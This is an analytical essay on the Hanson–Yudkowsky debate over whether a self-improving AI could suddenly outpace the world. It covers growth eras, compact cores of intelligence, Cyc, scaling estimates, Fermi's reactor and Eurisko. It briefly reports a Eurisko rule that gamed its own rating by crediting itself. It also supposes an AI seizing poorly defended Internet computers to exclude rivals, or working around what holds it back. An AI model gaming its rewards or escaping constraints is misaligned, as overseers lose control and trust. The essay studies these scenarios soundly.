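Hanson made his case without any assumptions about minds. In November 2008, he opened his debate with Yudkowsky by describing an imaginary company called UberTool. Companies use tools to make other tools, and sometimes those tools can be used to improve each other. For instance, a better text editor helps programmers write a better compiler, which they use to build a better editor. UberTool has found a set of tools that it believes can improve one another especially quickly. It plans to spend millions on the process and keep the main results to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

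Hanson asked his readers what it would take to convince them, as investors, that UberTool's plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement happen but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had been large and sustained enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky answered that the invention would have to rank with animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, though he thought farming set too low a standard. He would also distrust UberTool if it talked about return on investment, because people who believed in such a plan would not.

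The next day Hanson gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking, and who for years led a skilled team that did so. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood very early that computers were unusually good at improving the tools that improve computers, and he knew in some detail what those tools would look like. Hanson thought that if any small group could pull ahead of everyone else this way, it should have been Engelbart's. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

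Hanson doubted that Engelbart had lacked a few key ideas. He wrote that a trip through time to see modern software would probably have made little difference. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. His June 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, had given the general reason. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement to one of them improves the tractor only slightly. Most of the small gains come from builders and users rather than research laboratories. Secrecy would therefore hold UberTool back, because a company that hides its tools loses the outside users who would have improved them.

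Yudkowsky replied on 26 November in a post called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Engelbart*, the mouse made people more productive, but not much better at finding further gains in productivity. Engelbart's tools never improved the minds that used them. If a designer spends 10 per cent of the day handling the computer and 90 per cent thinking, perfect tools that eliminated the handling would make the designer at most about 11 per cent faster. A seed AI would work on improving the thinking itself.

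This explains well why Engelbart's loop was weak, but it does not show that a seed AI's loop would be strong. Redesigning a mind might also take thousands of small insights, and the AI would have to get them from somewhere. It could perhaps use copies of itself as its community, which Engelbart could not do. According to *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky still held, as in 1998, that such a process should either flatline or explode.

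The later history of computing fits Hanson's account better than the UberTool scenario. Engineers now use computers to design computers, and the tools Engelbart foresaw are widely used, but they spread through a whole industry, and no single firm used them to take over the world. Yudkowsky responded to the chip industry example in a separate December post, "Sustained Strong Recursion".

### Very fast growth without a single winner

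Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky had little to do with caution about speed. In IEEE Spectrum, he used estimates of population and economic output to divide the human past into three eras, each with a fairly steady growth rate.

| Era | Time to double | Speed compared with the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times as fast | 7 |
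| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times as fast | 10 by 2008 |

Each change of era took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double. If another change followed the pattern, Hanson wrote, the world economy would soon be doubling every week to every month. His ratios give a slightly slower result, since dividing a 15-year doubling time by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

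Hanson thought the likely cause of faster growth was machines able to do most human mental work, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. His preferred route was to scan a human brain in detail and run a model of it on a computer. Building the first such machine might cost many billions of dollars, but the first copy might cost only millions and the millionth copy thousands or less. Factories could then produce skilled workers much faster than families and schools can, and each new worker would cost less as computers got cheaper. Hanson thus forecast growth on nearly Yudkowsky's timescale without requiring the machines to become more intelligent than people or to improve their own design.

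The evidence for the pattern is thin, because it covers only two changes of era and, as Hanson acknowledged, the figures become more speculative the further back they go. He thought it foolish either to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the only record there is. Yudkowsky gave the record less weight because human brains had stayed much the same throughout both changes.

Faster growth affects who benefits, because the same lead in time puts the leader further ahead. Suppose two projects follow the same path and one is a year behind. If both double every 15 years, the leader is about 5 per cent larger. If they double every month, the leader is 4,096 times as large. A one-week lead would then make the leader about 17 per cent larger, roughly as much as a lead of three and a half years does at today's rate. Hanson could therefore accept monthly doubling and still expect no single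 winner, if rivals could catch up within days or weeks or if the leader's growth depended on theirs.

Hanson gave reasons to expect slower and more widely shared progress in *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post of June 2008. Taking the "outside view" means judging a new case by the record of similar ones, without relying on a theory of how it works. Hanson argued that the people who start a new kind of growth displace others less when information spreads easily and when the two groups depend on each other. Britain began the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, with which it was closely connected. Western Europe gained far more on the rest of the world. Because people were sharing information more easily and economies were joining up over greater distances, Hanson expected the next change to produce "only a moderate amount of inequality".

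Yudkowsky asked what distinguished Engelbart's case from the two earlier occasions when something had taken over the world. He presumably meant the first life and the human brain, and did not mean farming or industry. Hanson accepted that such takeovers had happened. He wrote that the ancestors of present life seem to have left no trace of any rival form, while farming and industry produced much less inequality among competitors. He attributed the difference mainly to information having become much harder to keep from leaking.

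On 16 November Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the leading firm gets ahead of its competitors. A firm is more likely to pull away if early wins help it win again, if it can easily seize something valuable, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. Rivals stay closer when they can copy one another, use the same standards, or trade with one another. Yudkowsky objected to the title, "Friendliness Factors", because a dominant AI might still be Friendly in his sense. After Hanson reworded a sentence in response, Yudkowsky agreed with all fifteen factors.

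He then added some of his own, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress. He wrote that recursivity and the advantage from early wins explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. He also thought that AI projects with different values would be less willing to share than Engelbart had been with his mouse, and that an AI might take over the poorly defended computers on the Internet and then keep other AIs out. Hanson added many of these suggestions to his list, but he was not sure he understood recursivity, and he did not see AIs gaining more from early wins than human teams with tools did.

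Most of their disagreement is contained in that exchange. People can easily copy a leader whose work they can see, as a farmer can see a neighbour's crops, but they would struggle to copy a project that keeps its code secret and finishes in a few weeks. Hanson answered that such a project would also cut itself off from the suppliers, customers and users on whom growth had always depended. His answer is convincing only if the AI needs them, which nobody could test in 2008. Even Hall, who expected no group to be in control, accepted that AIs might differ in ability much more than people do, and that an early lead in the race for resources might matter more among AIs.

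The two sides ended closer to agreement on speed than on who would benefit. By 11 December Yudkowsky had allowed that the preparatory work could take years and the takeoff two years instead of a week. Hanson had accepted before the debate began that growth could be very fast. During it he granted that small teams had at times suddenly acquired disproportionate power, but he could recall no case in which they had done so by rapidly improving one another's tools. Neither changed his position on whether a single AI could suddenly acquire such power, and they debated the question again in person in 2011.

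### An explosion that begins in a laboratory

That same year two AI researchers, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, defended a view between those two. Goertzel was an editor of the book that contained Yudkowsky's 2002 paper. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), they argued that an explosion was very likely once an AI was qualified to work in an AI laboratory. An AI that could do every job around the house might count as generally intelligent and still not be qualified. With only that sort of AI, growth would continue as usual, since human thought would still set the pace. They dated the start of the explosion from the day a well-qualified AI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory".

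This rules out the version of seed AI in which a crude program reaches the human level mostly on its own. People would have to build nearly all of that ability first, and Goertzel and Loosemore did not count the years spent building it as part of the explosion. Hall's secretaries and truck drivers belong to those years, so his forecast and theirs conflict less than the titles of their papers suggest.

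Goertzel and Loosemore used "explosion" to mean a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level of intelligence. They admitted that no precise measure of intelligence extends that far, and mostly had in mind the rate at which an AI makes discoveries. They were willing to call even a century-long climb an explosion of sorts. They suggested, as examples, that the first AI to undergo such a rise might take five years to double its intelligence if it needed an unusual supercomputer with slow-moving owners, or two months if it ran open-source software on ordinary machines. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, so at a steady pace it would take fifty years in the first case and twenty months in the second. Both are soft takeoffs by Yudkowsky's definition. However, Goertzel and Loosemore expected the pace to increase as hardware became cheaper and AIs helped to improve it.

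They also thought copying experts, which Hall had left out of his calculation, was one of the main causes of an explosion. Once an AI became a world expert in some field, its owners could copy it to create a community of collaborators immediately. If the AI needed a supercomputer, people could build perhaps hundreds of suitable machines with a massive effort, but probably not a million within a couple of years. This shortage of machines would slow the early part of the explosion without stopping it.

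Slow experiments worried them less than they had worried More. Laboratories complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, they argued, not that nature is too slow. It would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits of available talent and experimental speed at the same time, so more scientists should be able to find faster ways to experiment. This argument is persuasive for their own example, a doubling of the number of scientists, but much less so for a thousandfold increase, because removing the shortage of scientists would expose the limit on experimental speed. They conceded that nobody could fully understand this factor in advance.

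If an AI's own software proved too complicated for it to improve, they thought it could move to faster hardware instead. Yudkowsky had wanted to avoid depending on faster hardware since 1998. An AI that ordered its hardware from chip makers would again be part of the economy Hall described, and would have to wait for deliveries like any other customer.

Goertzel and Loosemore did not expect a single secret project to produce the intelligence explosion alone, because a lone inventor would be unlikely to outpace teams, and a team would be unlikely to keep such long and difficult work hidden. Once a prototype came close to working, they expected governments around the world to do everything they could to finish first, as the United States had done with the Apollo programme. Such a race would bring in money and people, but it would also give each government a strong reason to stop sharing what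 it learned, and Hanson's forecast of moderate inequality depends on that sharing.

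## Does general intelligence rest on a small core?

How far one project can get ahead of its rivals depends partly on how much there is to discover. If general intelligence rests on a small core of algorithms or insights, one project might find the last piece and get far ahead. Hanson thought better tools come from thousands of small improvements. If better minds do too, the leading project will probably get many of the improvements it needs from other people.

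Yudkowsky's writings take different positions on whether intelligence has a compact core, though summaries of the debate often say he believed it does. In 2000 and 2002 he denied that intelligence rests on a few simple principles. In 2006 he withdrew the denial without adopting the opposite view, and in 2008 he gave an argument from human evolution that supports one kind of compact core but not the others.

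### Four claims in one phrase

"Compact core" can mean that a short program could contain everything an adult mind knows and does. It can mean that only the learning program is short and that it produces a very large mind from experience. It can also be a claim about research, either that few insights are still missing or that a small team could find them.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. A short program can be hard to find. A six-digit safe code is short, for example, but someone who tries a new code every ten seconds may need almost four months to find it. Testing one good idea can also require a huge laboratory. A handful of physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964, but it took thousands of people until 2012 to confirm that it exists.

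A hard takeoff does not require the finished mind to be small. A computer can send a terabyte over a ten-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes, so even a very large mind could copy itself quickly. Size matters more if, as Yudkowsky expected, an AI has to understand its own code to improve it. A larger mind is harder to understand, especially if most of it is learned data that nobody wrote.

A short learning program would make it easier for an AI to improve how it learns, but would not be enough for a takeoff within weeks. If the program needs three months to turn experience into a mind, the AI has to wait three months for the full benefit of each change.

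A takeoff within weeks requires the AI to make the remaining discoveries in that time. These are only the ones still missing when the takeoff begins, however many people have already made. With twenty left, the AI could spend a day on each and finish in under three weeks. With ten thousand left, it would have to make one about every three minutes to finish in the same time.

The size of the team has little to do with how fast a takeoff happens. It affects whether the takeoff is local, but even a company of five thousand people could produce a local takeoff if it stayed ahead. The claim about team size mattered most to the Singularity Institute, which planned to build the AI itself with a couple of dozen people.

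### Physics envy and the five levels

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky denied that a few simple principles would be enough to build a mind, even with a lot of hardware or a lot of knowledge. He thought earlier researchers had believed in such recipes because they worked in small projects, on computers weaker than a later pocket calculator, and adopted theories of the mind under which those resources would be enough. He wrote that a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, so he wanted a whole industry to work on it.

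Within months he was planning for a small private team, with the industry only as a fallback. But he still denied that a few principles would be enough. By the end of 2000, then, he thought a small team could build something very complicated.

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in the 2002 paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. Physicists had discovered equations that explain many different phenomena, and he thought AI researchers had spent fifty years looking for a similar principle behind intelligence. He called this "physics envy". Some researchers would choose logic, others parallel processing, and each group promised that the rest of the mind would follow. When it didn't, researchers dropped the idea as a failed theory instead of keeping it as a useful part. He was surprised, for example, that almost nobody had reused the self-modifying rules of Lenat's Eurisko, even for a modest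 job like adjusting another program's settings.

The techniques that researchers did reuse, such as search trees and neural networks, work alone. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Yudkowsky granted that people could train one on a wide range of problems, but wrote that "Genericity is not the same as generality." He thought promoters who claimed that neural networks shared the brain's architecture should at most have compared them to an earthworm's brain.

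He proposed instead a system of interdependent parts on five levels. He illustrated most of the levels by asking readers to picture a triangular light bulb.

- Code is the lowest level and corresponds to neurons.
- Sensory modalities are systems such as sight, which detect edges, shading and texture and can also produce mental images.
- Concepts are patterns that a mind draws from experience and stores for reuse, such as "triangular" and "light bulb".
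- Thoughts combine concepts for a single occasion. To picture the bulb, a mind has to apply a flat shape to a solid object. Yudkowsky got a pyramid, and then found that he had rounded its edges, because sharp glass cuts. He estimated that this took less than a second.
- Deliberation is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something. Working out how to manufacture the bulb would take deliberation.

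He did not expect programmers to write all of this by hand. Evolution built the circuits that detect edges, but people learn what a butterfly is by seeing butterflies, so he wanted programmers to write the senses and let the AI form its own concepts. He expected the first version to be crude. If it had the right parts in simplified form, it might be a "complete but imbecilic mind" that could help with its own development. It would still need a great deal of machinery, and he warned that five levels would achieve nothing unless they were the right five.

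The paper thus rejects both a short finished mind and a short list of principles. It is less clear about the length of the learning program, because of a figure Yudkowsky used for another purpose. Human DNA has about three billion letters of four kinds, so recording it takes two bits per letter, or about 750 megabytes in total. Yudkowsky did not call this figure a limit, but it can serve as one, because everything a newborn's brain inherits through its genes has to fit into those 750 megabytes, along with the instructions for the rest of the body.

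This limit applies to the learning program, not to the finished mind. A brain has a hundred trillion synapses, or about 17,000 for every bit in the genome. Genes cannot list the connections, so growth and experience have to supply most of the detail.

Even as a limit on the learning program, the figure may not be reliable, because a genome works only inside a living cell, and a programmer might have to write code for much of what the cell's chemistry does. Also, 750 megabytes is not especially small. At 40 characters a line, it is almost 19 million lines of code, which leaves plenty of room for five complicated levels. The genome also took more than three billion years to evolve.

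### The revision of 2006

Eric Baum, a computer scientist who wrote *What Is Thought?*, told Yudkowsky on the SL4 list in July 2006 that he had enjoyed the 2002 paper and agreed that the computation behind intelligence must have depth and complexity. Yudkowsky replied that he no longer talked this way and now called a process complex only if he knew specifically how it was complex. Otherwise, he said, the word was like "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once said burning things released. It sounded like an explanation, but nobody could use it to make predictions.

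He called his earlier view "the right mistake to make at the time" because it had led him to study many subjects. He would have read less widely if he had made the opposite mistake of thinking he knew intelligence was simple. The message is therefore poor evidence that he had come to believe in a compact core; he had stopped claiming to know either way. He still defended the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, which did not depend on the answer.

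Baum had suggested that the top level of a mind might know very little, like an auctioneer who compares bids from other parts of the mind and accepts the highest without knowing what any of them is for. This part could stay fixed while everything below it improved. Yudkowsky answered that the complexity of a process is separate from how much it knows. A giant table of stored answers is simple but can hold any amount of knowledge, while a programmer who invents a general method for stacking blocks without having seen them uses a complex process but hardly any knowledge of the blocks. He thought the whole AI could work on improving itself in either case, and that it made little difference which level did most of that work.

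They also disagreed about how hard the right software is to find. Baum thought the problem was NP-hard, which means, roughly, that no known method for solving every case stays fast as the cases get larger. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of perfect intelligence, but argued that evolution had only needed to find something slightly better each time, and had kept succeeding. If every step had been NP-hard, each equal gain in intelligence should have taken many times as many generations as the last, and he saw no sign of this in the human line. This is a good argument that a search can find improvements one at a time, but it leaves open how many an AI would need.

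### Ninety-five per cent of the same DNA

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote on 2 December 2008 that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of our DNA and that their brains have much the same overall anatomy as ours, yet only humans developed advanced technology. He thought this "lightly" suggested a threshold, as if adding the last gear to a machine made it far more powerful.

The difference looks very small by his own numbers. Five per cent of 750 megabytes is about 37 megabytes, and much of that probably has no effect on the brain. In the 2006 message he had also estimated that natural selection can store about one bit of information in the genome per generation. He put the relevant history at seven million years. At 25 years a generation, that is 280,000 generations and so 280,000 bits, or 35 kilobytes, about as much text as a long magazine article.

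That figure measures only the last step, from an ape's ability to a human's, and not the length of the whole design. If it is right, a project that had built the equivalent of an ape might be only a few insights short of a person. That would suit a hard takeoff, which depends only on what is still missing. But an ape's brain already has sight, memory, control of the body and some understanding of other apes. In 2002 Yudkowsky had written that evolution went from very complex intelligence without generality to very complex general intelligence, with deliberation as the final layer. Nobody in 2008 had built anything like the earlier layers.

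He listed several reservations himself. Humans and chimpanzees separated long enough ago for many changes to accumulate, so there may have been no single decisive change. Such a change could not literally have been a missing gear, because every ancestor had to function without it. The history of primates might also not apply at all to a machine that people design.

Baum thought language could explain how such a small genetic gap made such a large difference, because it had let people pass on ways of thinking and improve them over many generations. In 2006 Yudkowsky found it plausible that much of our mental software is cultural, because evolution can store so little information per generation. He accepted that a child raised without other people might be little more capable than a chimpanzee. But he didn't think this would prove that the software came from other people, since a child raised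 in total darkness would be blind even though light doesn't contain the software for seeing.

He compared cultural instructions to levers on a machine. The advice to try to disprove a theory may make a person a better thinker, but carving it on a rock doesn't make the rock think. Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate with people through symbols, had acquired some interesting parts of human culture but still could not learn at a college level.

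Kanzi's case shows that culture does little without the right brain, and the isolated child suggests that such a brain also needs culture to achieve much. A small change to the brain may have mattered so much because it allowed knowledge to accumulate. If so, the results took tens of thousands of years to appear. An AI with the same ability could start from what people have already written down, saving most of that time. It would have to discover anything further for itself, and the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't indicate how quickly it could do so.

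### The dispute over Cyc

Hanson, who had long held that growth comes from many small gains, thought knowledge mattered more than design. The test case was Cyc, which Lenat began in 1984. Its staff entered everyday facts and rules by hand in a formal language, such as the rule that a person cannot be in two cities at once.

Hanson defended the project in a blog post of 10 December 2008. He thought Lenat had reasonably concluded from Eurisko that researchers overrate architecture and that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. On this view, people should enter knowledge by hand until a program knows enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. Hanson also thought researchers were too comfortable starting every project from scratch, which was close to a complaint Yudkowsky had made in 2002. He argued that if Yudkowsky considered Eurisko the best AI yet built, he should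 take its designer's conclusion seriously.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc stored its knowledge in the wrong form, and in December 2008 he wrote that he would not fear it even on a computer the size of the Moon. In the 2002 paper he had imagined programmers who do not know how a computer adds two numbers, so they build an "expert system" for arithmetic by recording that two and two make four, that twenty-one and sixteen make thirty-seven, and so on. For the 32-bit numbers of an ordinary processor, the table would need eighteen billion billion entries. A small circuit that adds the numbers bit by bit replaces all of them. He thought databases of common sense had a similar fault. "Hamburger" was only a label linked to other labels, and if someone renamed all the labels at random, nobody could tell which had meant hamburger and which had meant chair.

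Both men expected a capable mind to contain an enormous amount of knowledge, but they disagreed about whether a program needs a large store of hand-entered knowledge before it can learn well. If it does, progress is gradual and projects gain by pooling what they have. If it doesn't, a program could acquire the knowledge rapidly once someone finds a good learning method, and the project that finds it might gain a large lead.

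### Short code and very large minds

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post of 2 December took a position in between. He guessed that an AI's working code would be fairly small and that people would already have optimised it well, while the mind would be a vast collection of numbers and connections that the code had learned. He thought such an AI might be able to build a better successor but have little success in reorganising its own network.

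This is a fair description of the language models that came later. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its parameters start as random numbers. During training, the program reads a passage, predicts what comes next, compares its prediction with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In a later stage, the model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this stage as teaching models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

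The program that does the basic training can be very short. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published one called nanoGPT, which has about 600 lines and can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. It relies on far longer general-purpose libraries, and leading companies' own programs are surely longer too. But the models are huge. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion pieces of text.

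The table sets these sizes beside the biological ones, with two bytes for each parameter.

| Item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Code of nanoGPT, without libraries | 30 kilobytes |
| What selection could store in seven million years, at one bit a generation | 35 kilobytes |
| Five per cent of the human genome | 37 megabytes |
| Parameters of the smallest GPT-2 | 250 megabytes |
| Human genome | 750 megabytes |
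| Parameters of the largest Llama 3.1 | 810 gigabytes |
| Synapses of a human brain, at one byte each | 100 terabytes |

Modern AI is strong evidence against the idea that a finished mind could be a short program. Llama's parameters take up about a thousand times as much space as the human genome, and researchers have not found a way to write such a model as a short program. Modern AI also suggests that a short program can learn to produce such a mind, at least for the abilities these models have. A few pages of code, with standard libraries and enough text and computing power, produce a system that can write, translate and program.

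This result goes against the 2002 paper. Yudkowsky treated neural networks as generic tools that could help with the early stages of an AI but could not replace its many specialised parts. Programmers do not write separate systems for concepts, thoughts and deliberation in a language model. He may still have been right that intelligence is complicated, because training can produce complicated machinery inside the network, but people did not have to design that machinery first.

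Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right about Cyc. Models learn from a large part of what people have written, so Hanson was right that ability depends on a great store of accumulated knowledge, but he was wrong that people had to enter it by hand. Yudkowsky was right that a good learning method could collect the knowledge automatically. However, the method that worked is close to the kind of recipe he had rejected in 2000, which combined a few fairly simple principles with a great deal of hardware and knowledge.

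### How much comes from better algorithms

A short program could still contain many hard-won ideas. One way to measure their effect is to ask how much less computing a new model needs to match an old one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F according to

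C = k log F + b

where k is the benefit of more computing and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because models within a family share the same algorithms and data and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so each year's models needed about a sixth of the computing that the previous year's needed for the same capability.

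The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Better algorithms alone would have given about 0.3 units, slightly more than half. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to about 4.5 times as much computing each year. These estimates are very uncertain. The yearly saving in computing from better algorithms could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold, and their share of the gain anywhere from under a fifth to about nine-tenths.

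Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, puts the share higher. He wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A commenter on backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the company's strongest models could still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Kaplan can see figures that outsiders cannot, and his claim falls within the range that Ho and colleagues give.

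Neither source counts insights, and a sixfold saving could come from one excellent idea or several hundred small ones. "Algorithms" here also covers the choice of training data, which raises b in the equation just as a better method does, so the estimate cannot separate Yudkowsky's explanation from Hanson's. There has been at least one large single advance, the reasoning models of late 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But extending the earlier trend from September 2024 would have underestimated the next year's progress only slightly. That looks more like a steady supply of improvements than a few key insights with one still missing, though it does not rule out an undiscovered decisive insight.

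In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that hardware had run so far ahead of AI theory that getting the theory right could produce a sudden jolt. But the thousand-processor AI he imagined, at two billion operations a second for each processor, would need about 1.6 million years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The methods that eventually worked therefore required far more computing power as well as better theory. Better methods may exist. If the computing required could keep falling sixfold each year, eight more years would reduce the 1.6 million years to about one.

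Good ideas may also be hard to recognise without large computers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. One hypothetical example uses a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network handles each input. It saves about 10 per cent in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient. A team with only small computers might try the idea and discard it. Davidson thinks this weakens the case for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, but probably not by much, given how he guesses companies measure their progress.

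The need for computing is the main difficulty for the idea that a small team could find what is missing. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he credits algorithms with most of the progress. The two statements are consistent if finding better algorithms takes many experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. In this model, a team with a hundredth of another team's computing and equally good researchers advances at about an eighth of the speed.

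A small team does much better if it can copy. If the cost of training a model of a given ability falls sixfold each year, a project with a hundredth of the leader's training budget could match the leader's present model in about two and a half years, provided it learns of the improvements. One concern is that international agreements that monitor only the largest computing centres would miss such a project. But the project would still be following the leaders, and would depend on their discoveries leaking out or on making the same discoveries itself.

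## Does each improvement pay for the next?

Every year, AI companies have found better algorithms, but they have also hired more researchers and bought more computers to find them. In Yudkowsky's takeoff, the extra ability needed to find each improvement must come from earlier improvements. How far this can go depends on the multiplication factor, k, which is the size of each gain in ability divided by the size of the gain that made it possible.

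Suppose a program makes a change to itself that adds 10 per cent to its ability, and the extra ability lets it find another change that it would have missed. Let k be the ratio of each gain to the one before it. If k is 0.5, the second change adds 5 per cent of the original ability, the third adds 2.5 per cent, and the total stays below 20 per cent. If k is 0.9, the total approaches 100 per cent, which would double the program's original ability. For any k below 1, the limit is the first gain divided by (1 − k). If k is 1, every gain is as large as the first and the total has no limit.

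| k | Added after 10 gains | Added after 30 gains | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 300% | None |
| 1.1 | 159% | 1,645% | None |

The last row shows ordinary compound growth of 10 per cent a step. A value of k below 1 can still produce a large total gain. At 0.99 the gains would eventually run out, but by then the program would be eleven times as able as at the start. The Transcend Point in Yudkowsky's 1998 model is roughly the level of ability at which k reaches 1.

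How long the process takes also depends on the cycle time, which is the calendar time needed to find, build and test one improvement. Thirty cycles take 30 hours if each takes an hour, and two and a half years if each takes a month. A program with a k of 0.9 and hourly cycles would gain 65 per cent in its first ten hours and look explosive, but it would never get past double its original ability. If k were 1.1 and cycles were monthly, progress would look slow for a year, although the program's ability could grow without limit.

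In practice, k would also change as the AI improved itself. On the ladder from Yudkowsky's argument with Hanson, k falls to zero wherever the AI can't reach the next rung.

### Fermi's reactor

The letter k comes from nuclear physics. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi and his team started at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) retells the story.

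When a uranium atom splits, it gives off neutrons that can split other atoms. In a reactor, k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to in the next round. Fermi's reactor was a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. Adding bricks raised k because a neutron was then more likely to hit an atom before it escaped. Rods covered in cadmium lowered k by absorbing neutrons. The team pulled out a rod six inches at a time, and each time the neutron level rose and then settled. After Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, the level kept rising. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

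Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a tiny difference in k, the average number of further improvements each improvement leads to, can decide the outcome, and this is mathematically correct. If k is 0.9994, the process dies out, and if k is 1.0006, it keeps growing. An AI project might therefore get modest results for years until one more ordinary change starts growth that doesn't stop.

The reactor illustrates cycle time even better. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late, when short-lived products of the split atoms decayed. If every neutron had been released at once and k had still been 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling takes about 1,155 rounds in both cases, so the average round must have lasted about a tenth of a second in Fermi's pile and would have lasted less than a ten-thousandth of a second without the delay. The same k can therefore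 produce growth rates that differ more than a thousandfold.

The comparison fails in several ways. Fermi calculated in advance that the reaction would sustain itself between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, which he could do because he understood uranium and neutrons. Nobody can calculate k for an AI, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2013. Uranium atoms are also all alike, so the billionth splits as easily as the first, whereas a researcher who has made the easy improvements is left with the hard ones. That difference favours the critics. Another favours Yudkowsky, who pointed out that bricks do not push a cadmium rod back out, while an AI might look for a way around whatever was holding it back.

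He added in 2013 that he was not arguing by analogy. The reactor illustrates what would happen if k were above 1, but it is not a reason to think k would be above 1.

### What happened to Eurisko

In 2008 the best evidence about k in a real program was still Lenat's Eurisko. It grew out of AM, his mid-1970s program that explored mathematics using about 250 rules of thumb he had written. AM started from simple ideas about sets and reached numbers and primes. Then it slowed down, and Lenat decided that its rules did not suit the new concepts. In Eurisko he let the program rewrite the rules themselves. Each rule had a rating that rose when the rule led to something useful.

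Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller. Players at a national tournament in 1981 had to design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under a very long set of rules. Eurisko fought simulated battles overnight, and in the mornings Lenat reviewed the results and removed the poor ones. The program arrived at a fleet of 96 small, slow, heavily armed ships, which won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40 per cent.

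Rewriting the rules was harder than designing fleets. One rule reached the top rating by adding its own name to the list of rules responsible for valuable discoveries, and Lenat had to step in. He and the computer scientist John Seely Brown later explained the wider problem in a paper. AM had done well because its mathematical concepts were short pieces of code, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful concept, whereas a small change to a rule of thumb seldom produced another useful rule. On this account, k was low because few of Eurisko's changes to its own rules were useful.

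Lenat concluded that a program needs a great deal of knowledge before it can learn well, and Hanson agreed. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko stalled because its feedback was weak. In December 2008 he compared it to someone who buys a bond that pays little interest, since its improvements helped it find others, but too few to keep it going. Both explanations fit the record, which shows that improvements led to too few others but not whether Eurisko lacked knowledge or needed a better design.

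### Bonds and chip designers

The bond comes from a parable in Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, which he wrote in answer to claims that computing was already a self-improving process. A friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. He now earns $100,500 and thinks he has discovered compound interest. But his income rises only once, because he spends the $500 as well, and the compiler that compiles itself also gains only once.

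The post suggests telling the two cases apart by imagining that the friend receives an unexpected $10,000 and seeing how much his income rises. If he invests half of any windfall at 5 per cent, his income rises by $250 a year. If he invests a tenth of 1 per cent of it, his income rises by 50 cents a year. Even real reinvestment can be slow. Someone who starts with $100,000 in bonds at the same rate and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest increases the money by 4 per cent a year and needs about 18 years to double it.

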